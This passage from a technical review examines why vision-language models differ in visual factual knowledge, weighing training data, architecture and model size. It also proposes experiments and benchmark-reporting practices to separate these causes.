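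Changing the encoder changed both the architecture and the training data. DFN-CLIP is larger than the CLIP encoder it replaced and takes in slightly larger images, and its developers trained it on different images and captions. Without caption training, switching to DFN-CLIP raised naming by only 2.8 points and lowered general ability by 2.5.

The two sets of captions differ greatly in quality. LLaVA's captions, such as "front panel bracket cover for suzuki", come from the web and average about 10 words. PixMo's come from people describing each image aloud and average 169 words. Yet models trained on the web captions scored 1.6 points higher on naming. That difference is probably noise, since the team's reproduction of LLaVA scored 1.4 points below the released model, but the more detailed captions did not help.

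The team suspected that a frozen backbone could not make full use of good captions, so they trained the connector alone for the first 20% of the steps and then trained the backbone with it. This helped naming about equally with either set of captions, so PixMo's still had no advantage. The 5.5-point gain came from letting more of the model's parameters change, which helped it learn more from the same captions, rather than from new data or a new design.

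### How much credit each change deserves

The effect of each change in the table depends on the order in which the changes are made. A model with Vicuna, the CLIP encoder and no caption training scored 52.8%. Adding LLaVA's captions raised the score by 5.1 points, and then replacing Vicuna with Qwen2 raised it by another 5.1. In the opposite order, Qwen2 added 8.6 points and the captions only 1.6. Both orders end at 63.0%, but the captions appear as important as the backbone only when they are added first.

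With both the better encoder and a trainable backbone, the score reached 73.4%. Qwen2-VL-7B, which has the same backbone and type of encoder, scored 85.5% when the team gave it the same instruction data. The Stanford team attributes most of the remaining 12-point gap to the amount of training. Alibaba trained Qwen2-VL on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 7,000 times as many as the 200 million in LLaVA's caption set.

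That explanation is plausible, but the team lacked the resources to test it. Qwen2-VL also differs in architecture, and its training data differs in content as well as amount. The scores for each subject give some support to the idea that the data matters. Qwen2-VL was ahead by 19 points on flowers and 20 on pets, but only by about 5 on dishes and on ImageNet. Dishes and ImageNet left less room for improvement, but Qwen2-VL also eliminated a smaller share of the errors there, about a third or less, compared with about half on flowers and pets. Training on more named flowers and breeds would produce this pattern, whereas a better architecture might be expected to help more evenly.

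### The same data with and without an encoder

The Stanford experiments all kept LLaVA's basic arrangement of encoder, connector and backbone. Shukor and colleagues varied the arrangement, training 457 models from scratch, some with a separate vision encoder and others without one. The standard training mixture for both kinds was 45% captioned images, 45% documents that combine text and images, and 10% plain text.

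Their main measure was loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. They described it with the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other terms are constants fitted to the results. For both designs, the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computing power C was roughly proportional to C^−0.049. At that rate, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. The models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, but the difference shrank as the models grew.

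Loss is a poor guide to factual knowledge, because rare names make up very little of the text that a model has to predict. Shukor and colleagues also tested a few instruction-tuned models with 1.5 billion parameters on benchmarks including OK-VQA, which uses questions about photographs to test outside knowledge. The model with an encoder scored 50.1% and the one without scored 52.1%. A 2-point difference between two single models is weak evidence for either design.

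The encoders in this experiment were trained from scratch, so the results fit Ge and colleagues' finding that an encoder helps mostly through what it has already learned. Some of the apparent effect of architecture may therefore come from training data.

Shukor and colleagues also compared native training with starting from a text model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The native models caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but they might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and mixed documents. The text model's earlier training gave it a large head start, so this comparison does not hold the data fixed.

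### The same design with more image data

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of image-text data while keeping the design fixed. Unlike most such studies, it included a test of visual factual knowledge, SimpleVQA. The models have no separate encoder, and the largest uses 3 billion parameters per token. Each version of that model trained on 250 billion tokens of plain text plus a different amount of image-text data. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the text-only trivia test TriviaQA for comparison.

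| Image-text tokens | SimpleVQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | not tested | 56.1 |
| 25 billion | 9.0 | 57.9 |
| 50 billion | 10.7 | 57.5 |
| 75 billion | 14.0 | 57.9 |

Tripling the image-text data raised the SimpleVQA score by more than half but did not change the TriviaQA score. The extra data therefore seems to have helped the model identify what it saw, or connect what it saw to facts, without adding to the facts it could recall from text.

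With 75 billion image-text tokens, increasing the model's active parameters from 874 million to 3 billion raised its SimpleVQA score from 9.0% to 14.0% and its TriviaQA score from 39.9% to 57.9%. Compared with tripling the image-text data, this roughly 3.4-fold increase helped about as much with visual questions and far more with text questions.

The SimpleVQA scores are noisy, though. In the run with 25 billion image-text tokens, the score fell from 10.5% to 9.0% during the last 50 billion tokens of training. The effect of model size also depends on the prompt. The scores above come from prompts with three worked examples; without examples, the larger model scored 9.1% and the smaller one 8.8%. The runs with more image-text data were also up to 18% longer, so they used more computing power.

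The same study estimated that, for predicting the text in image-text data, the best use of ten times the computing power is to train a model about 4 times as large on about 2.4 times as many tokens. Shukor and colleagues instead recommend increasing model size and data roughly equally. Both estimates are based on loss, and the best division for learning rare names could be quite different.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that vision needs much more data than language. Its models learn to generate images as well as text, so the result may not apply to models that only have to name what they see. This result, too, comes from measurements of loss, not of factual knowledge.

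### Two pairs of released models

Successive models from one developer, such as Qwen2-VL-72B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can look like natural experiments. These two are the same size and almost equally good at VisualSimpleQA's text questions, but the newer one scored 14 points higher on the questions with pictures. Neither size nor a larger store of facts that the model can recall from text can explain that gain.

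A change in willingness to guess cannot explain it either. Wang and colleagues report that the newer model declined to answer slightly more of the picture questions (6.0% against 3.4%) and still answered more of them correctly. The 7-billion-parameter versions show a similar pattern. The newer one scored 2.4 points lower on the text questions and 6.2 points higher on the picture questions, although the gain is barely larger than the margin of error for 500 questions.

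The improvement must therefore lie in how the models learned to use images, but several things changed there at once:

- The multimodal training grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to more than 4 trillion, and its content changed too.
- Alibaba replaced the encoder based on DFN-CLIP with a new one that it trained from scratch.
- The language backbone changed from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5.
- The instruction data and later training also changed.

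The whole gain could have come from more named images in the training data. It could also have come from an encoder that picks out small details better, since the relevant part of most VisualSimpleQA pictures is small. To separate the two effects, Alibaba would have to train the old encoder on the new data, or the new encoder on the old data.

Zhou and colleagues found a 34-point gap on WorldVQA between Moonshot's Kimi-VL-16B-A3B and Kimi K2.5, but the two models differ in backbone, training data and later training. The older Kimi-VL has 16 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion in total. Their encoders are similar in size, since both are versions of Moonshot's MoonViT with roughly 400 million parameters. A bigger encoder therefore doesn't explain the gain, although a better-trained one might.

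Size alone could explain between about a third and most of the 34-point difference. Kimi K2.5 has about 60 times as many parameters as the smaller model. If each tenfold increase adds 7 points, as the two sizes of Qwen3-VL suggest, the extra parameters would add about 12 points. If it adds 16, as Li found for text questions, they would add about 29. The rest could come from the data, from other changes in training, or from Moonshot having built both the test and the two models.

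### Relative effects, and whether they hold for larger models

In these experiments, changing what a model had learned from usually mattered more than changing its design. Tripling the image-text data added 5 points on SimpleVQA, and replacing one 7-billion-parameter backbone with another added 7.5 on naming. Removing the encoder while keeping the same data changed the OK-VQA score by only 2 points. The tests and models differ too much to calculate a ratio between the two effects. No experiment here varied both data and design in the same models and then tested them on factual questions.

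Shukor and colleagues found a small effect of design in models whose parts were all trained together, on up to hundreds of billions of tokens. The LLaVA models, in which Venhoff and colleagues found the largest loss of recall, had far less joint training. Design could matter a good deal when training is short and very little when it is long.

The exact sizes of these effects probably do not carry over to frontier models, because they vary even among 7-billion-parameter models. In the Stanford experiments, caption training added an average of 6.1 points on naming with Vicuna as the backbone but only 0.4 with Qwen2. Both caption sets had fewer than a million images, so the results give little indication of what another million captioned images would add to a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

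Scaling formulas carry over better to larger models, at least for loss. Shukor and colleagues fitted theirs to models with up to about 4 billion parameters and predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model with reasonable accuracy. They leave open whether the formula holds for extremely large models.

Small experiments may also understate the value of images. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of models on identical text, replacing every image with blank padding for one model in each pair. On text that accompanied images, the blank-padded models had a loss 3.4% higher at the smallest amount of compute and 8.1% higher at the largest. On plain text, both models in each pair had almost the same loss. The benefit from images was therefore still growing at the end of the range. However, the largest models used only 3 billion parameters per token, and the researchers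 did not measure visual factual knowledge.

The best evidence from very large models concerns general ability. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected the encoder from Kimi K2.6 to several text-only language models and trained only the connector. With Qwen3 backbones, scores on MMMU-Pro, a test of academic questions with images, rose from 31.9% at 4 billion parameters to 45.3% at 14 billion, then fell to 43.4% at 32 billion. GLM-5.2, with 743 billion parameters, scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. On simpler perception tasks with a single image, it scored 50.9%, slightly below the 52.6% of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. GLM-5.2 was trained with different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it does suggest that a much larger backbone can add knowledge without improving image perception.

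Training examples still made a large difference at that size. Lee and colleagues trained GLM-5.2's connector further on 1,000 examples of a task about artistic style, leaving the encoder and the backbone unchanged. The model's accuracy on a separate test of the same skill rose from 53.8% to 76.9%. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar benefit from training LLaVA's connector on ImageNet, so the benefit of targeted examples is not limited to small models. However, a model can learn a narrow visual skill like judging artistic style from a few examples, while it has to learn the name of each rare bird or building separately.

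## How to separate the causes in benchmark results

Each possible cause of a gap in how often two models give false answers should make the gap grow, shrink or vanish under different conditions. In the table, the gap is the difference in false answers as a share of all questions, and each row assumes that one cause acts alone.

| Cause | Rarer entities | Entities both models saw equally often | Question names the entity | Models have equal parameters | Every model must answer |
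| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Grows | Vanishes | Shrinks, if named pictures were lacking | Remains | Remains |
| Architecture | Unclear | Remains | Shrinks | Remains | Remains |
| Size | Grows | Remains | Mostly remains | Vanishes | Remains |
| Training to abstain | Probably grows | Remains | Remains | Remains | Shrinks |

The last column is the easiest to test because it needs only a different prompt. GPT-5.1's rate of false answers on WorldVQA is 17.3 points lower than that of the largest Qwen3-VL. If GPT-5.1 had to answer the questions it declined, and got a tenth of them right, the gap would shrink to 2.6 points.

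### Where the predictions overlap

A gap between two models that widens as the things pictured get rarer is weak evidence that training-data coverage is the cause, because differences in model size or abstention would also widen it. Comparing the models on things they saw equally often in training separates coverage from size. If both saw ten labelled pictures of a warbler, the larger model might still remember it better, but coverage could not explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the gap should stop widening at some point, because no model can name the rarest things.

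Whether poor coverage or architecture causes the gap, it should shrink when the question names the entity. One way to separate the two causes is to keep only the entities that the model can name from the picture. If the model names an entity but gets a fact about it wrong, a shortage of named pictures is unlikely to be the reason, but late recognition could be. This method can't separate a weak encoder from poor coverage, because both cause naming failures.

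A gap that remains at equal exposure could also come from later training, such as the rewards that Min and colleagues used to improve recognition. They describe the model's knowledge as largely unchanged and expect the method to help most in models that already have more knowledge. Two models with the same architecture and equal exposure to a bird could therefore still differ in how well they use what they learned.

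Data quality should be tested separately, with the pictures and the number of times each name appears held fixed. Researchers could train one model on 100 correctly captioned pictures of each dog breed, and a second on the same pictures with a fifth of the names swapped between similar breeds, so that each name still appears 100 times. Any difference in how well the models name breeds would then come from caption accuracy, not coverage. Replacing "Bichon Frise" with "a white dog" would not isolate accuracy, because it also reduces how often the name appears.

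Studies of data quality usually change several things at once. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI held architecture, training recipe and computing power fixed and changed only the data. The average score of a 2-billion-parameter model on 20 benchmarks rose by 11.7 points. The company removed duplicates, filtered examples, changed the mixture and added synthetic data, so the result does not show which change mattered. Much of the gain came from tests of locating objects in pictures. The average gain was 15.4 points on the 11 benchmarks whose formats had guided the curation, but only 4.8 without the four location tests.

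### Crossing data with architecture

A factorial experiment trains a model for every combination of the factors under study. The smallest version for data and architecture has four combinations:

1. Prepare two training sets with the same number of tokens. One has 10 named pictures of each rare entity and the other has 100, with pictures of ordinary scenes making up the difference.
2. Choose two architectures of the same size, such as one with a vision encoder and one without.
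3. Train all four combinations with the same computing power and the same later training. Repeat each run from several random starting points.
4. Ask every model the same factual questions, once with the picture and once with the name.

Suppose the extra named pictures add 10 points with an encoder and 4 without. The average effect of the data is 7 points, and the interaction (the difference between the two effects) is 6 points. A team that tested only one architecture would report an effect of either 10 or 4 points and could not know that the effect depended on the architecture.

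The repeats matter because scores vary between training runs. DatologyAI's scores on individual capabilities had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between repeated runs on the uncurated data. With that much variation, the estimated data effect would have a margin of error of about ±5 points with one run per combination and about ±3 with three. The margins for the interaction would be twice as large.

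*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) ran a larger factorial experiment on small text models with about 51 million active parameters. It tested five changes to the architecture and optimiser, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations and training each twice. One change, an extra gate on the attention layers, lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline, so a researcher testing one change at a time would have recommended it. Averaged across the tested combinations, however, the gate had almost no effect.

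Sengupta's experiment also shows two ways to go wrong. The first is to test only half of the combinations of factors, which saves money but makes some effects impossible to tell apart, however often researchers repeat the runs. With only two factors, testing all four combinations is affordable. The second is to change model size along with architecture. The largest gain came from mixture-of-experts layers, which also tripled the total number of parameters, so the gain may be partly due to size.

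"The same size" is ambiguous for multimodal models too. Shukor and colleagues matched models with and without an encoder in three ways: by total parameters, by the size of the language model alone, and by computation. When total parameters are equal, the model without an encoder has a larger language model, which might help it recall more facts.

No study described here varies data and architecture independently and then tests visual factual knowledge, but several teams have run parts of that experiment. For architecture, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without an encoder, trained on the same data mixture at 11 sizes from 1.1 to 44 billion total parameters. At the largest budget measured, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss on multimodal data. The gap was narrowing,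 and the fitted curves meet at about 6 × 10²¹ calculations, far below the paper's estimate of roughly 10²⁵ for Kimi K2.5.

That forecast may not hold for naming rare things, because naming is closer to captioning than to science or mathematics, and the curves meet much later for captions. The models that used the pretrained encoder also had the benefit of its earlier training data, so a clean factorial experiment would train the encoder from scratch or count that data as part of the budget.

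Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, kept the encoder and the total data fixed, at 56 billion tokens of text and captions, and varied only the point at which images entered training. Models trained on images only after all the text had lower caption loss than models trained on both from the start. This advantage shrank from 0.159 to 0.095 as the models grew from 300 million to 1 billion parameters, and it did not lead to consistently better scores on three visual benchmarks. A factorial experiment should therefore include more than one model size and measure factual accuracy directly.

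*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared test bed for comparing training data. Participants choose from 6 trillion tokens and train models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on fixed token budgets. The proportions of different kinds of data mattered more than filtering out poor examples. The best mixture brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 63.6% on a set of 33 tasks, 5.4 points above the previous best open dataset. An average over so many tasks does not show whether the model got better at naming rare things, but adding a test like WorldVQA to the test bed could.

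### Inserting invented entities

Real entities differ in more than frequency. A famous landmark may also be easier to recognise than an obscure one, and nobody knows how often a closed model has seen either. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing the entities:

1. Create several thousand fictional birds, buildings and products, each with a name, a few facts and a set of generated pictures.
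2. Assign them at random to groups that will appear 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times in training. Vary the number of named pictures separately from the number of text passages.
3. Mix them into the training data of every model in the comparison.
4. Test each model with new pictures and with the names, and plot accuracy against the number of exposures.

Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups must come from exposure or chance. If two architectures differ at the same number of exposures, coverage cannot be the reason. The group with no exposures shows how often a model gets answers right by guessing.

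Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, used this design for text in two languages. They inserted 2,048 invented facts in 16 groups, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. Their analysis carries over directly to pictures and text. For questions that show a picture, researchers would fit

accuracy = a + b₁ × (named pictures) + b₂ × (text passages)

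and b₂ / b₁ would then measure how much a text passage is worth compared with a named picture. If the ratio were higher for one architecture than for another, that design would be better at connecting pictures with what it had read. Between English and Arabic, Gaber and colleagues found a ratio of only 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. The straight line is an approximation, since accuracy actually rises roughly with the logarithm of exposure.

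The closest multimodal example is *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* by Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), who invented 100 people and made 100 training photographs and 100 written descriptions of each. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 to name the people from photographs alone or from descriptions alone, then tested it on new examples of both. Knowledge learned in one form carried over only partly to the other.

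Wen and colleagues' results separate the effect of model size from that of training data, which benchmark scores cannot do. Increasing the model from 4 billion to 12 billion and 27 billion parameters raised accuracy with both photographs and descriptions, but the share that carried over hardly changed. Adding captioned pictures of other invented people raised that share, but adding ordinary captioned photographs did not. The experiment used an already trained model and a small, uniform set of faces, so the same kinds of pictures could have different effects during full pretraining.

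Researchers can also remove real information from the training data instead of adding invented information. Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, trained models on computer-generated scenes of simple objects to answer questions about pictures and to draw pictures from text. In some runs they removed a colour or shape from the captions and questions but kept it in the drawing examples. Accuracy on questions about that colour or shape fell to the level of a model that had never seen it. An exposure count should therefore include only examples in which the model produces text from a picture, at least for basic attributes like these.

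Insertion can be combined with a comparison of architectures. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series does this for text, giving every architecture 100 exposures to each invented biography. A multimodal version would be the most direct test of whether architecture matters when exposure is equal.

The main weakness is that generated birds may be easier to tell apart than real warblers, and a model might learn to recognise the image generator's style. The design also requires control over training, which outsiders lack for closed models. But Google or OpenAI could insert the same public set of invented entities into a training run and publish the resulting curve without revealing anything else about the training data.

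### Counting exposures in open training data

With open-data models, researchers can study real entities without training anything:

1. Choose models whose training data is public for every part, including the encoder and the language backbone.
2. For each entity in the benchmark, count the captioned pictures that show and name it, and the text passages that state the fact in question.
3. Estimate how accuracy changes with each count.
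4. Compare the models on entities that they saw about equally often.

Counting the images of each entity is difficult. Udandarao and colleagues searched captions for the words in each concept's name and used a tagging model to find images showing the concept. This method suits common concepts such as goldfish better than rare ones such as the chestnut shortwing, a bird in WorldVQA. The tagging model works from a predefined list and can miss things it does not recognise, so the counts are probably least reliable for the rarest entities. Researchers would need to check a sample of the images by hand.

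Text searches can also miss mentions of an entity that goes by several names, or count mentions of a different entity with the same name. *LMEnt* (2025) addresses this with 12 text models and a training set in which every mention of an entity is labeled. Searching by entity did better than searching for the name as text on 66% to 80% of entities. None of the studies here provides an equally complete multimodal resource.

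Even perfect counts of training exposure would show only a correlation, so this design works best alongside tests with invented entities, which can show whether the same curve appears when exposure is assigned at random. The design also excludes closed models and most open-weight ones, whose training data isn't public. It can therefore test whether exposure explains differences among open-data models, but not whether it explains the gap between open-weight and closed models.

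### What a regression across released models can show

A cheaper approach is to collect published scores and fit an equation such as

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × open + b₂ × log₁₀(parameters)

where "open" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one. The table shows eight invented models whose accuracy depends only on size.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Open-weight models | Closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
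| 10 billion | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| 100 billion | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 40% | 1 | 3 |

The open-weight models average 27.5% and the closed ones 37.5%. A regression without size therefore finds that openness "costs" 10 points. When size is added, with parameters measured in billions, the fitted equation is

accuracy = 10 + 10 × log₁₀(parameters) + 0 × open

and the apparent effect of openness is gone. At 100 billion and at 1 trillion parameters, the open-weight and closed models score the same.

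Model size could be misleading in the same way. If each tenfold increase in parameters also came with ten times as many captioned pictures, the regression would give the same result whether the parameters or the pictures caused the improvement. Adding the number of pictures to the regression would not help, because it would rise in step with size. Size and data are less closely linked in real models, but developers with more computing power tend to increase both together.

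Real models are also not independent observations. According to *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Molmo-7B-D and Qwen2-VL-7B share a language backbone, while Molmo and the LLaVA models share a vision encoder. If the shared language backbone lacks a fact, both models will probably get questions about it wrong. The sixteen models tested in WorldVQA may therefore provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones, which is too little to estimate the effects of data, architecture, size and abstention at once.

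The most serious problem is missing values. In the invented example, the sizes of all four closed models are unknown. Excluding models of unknown size would therefore leave no closed models in the regression, and it could not estimate the gap it was meant to explain.

A regression can still show which differences need explaining. If openness doesn't improve the prediction once size is included, there is no reason to look for a further effect of openness in that sample. A model far from the fitted line, such as one that answers far more factual questions correctly than others of its size, is worth studying more closely. Comparing models within a family is often more informative, because these models share more of their data and design.

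### What a benchmark report should disclose

Most of these comparisons depend on details that benchmark reports leave out. A report should include:

- A text-only version of each question that names the entity, with both scores for every model. In a pure naming test, the name is the answer, so the closest equivalent is a question about some fact that goes with the name.
- An estimate of each entity's frequency in a public dataset, and each model's accuracy at different frequencies. Ratings by another model, such as those that Wang and colleagues got from GPT-4o, are a poorer substitute, because they partly measure what that model knows.
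- Accuracy when every model must give its best guess, next to the ordinary score. Zhou and colleagues used such a prompt in their confidence test, but they report only calibration results from it.
- The share of questions that each model declined, with refusals to identify people separate from statements that it does not know.
- Whether each model could use search, image search or other tools, and who ran the test.
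- Confidence intervals for the differences between models, calculated from their answers to the same questions. Publishing the individual answers would let others check these intervals and compare the models on any subset.
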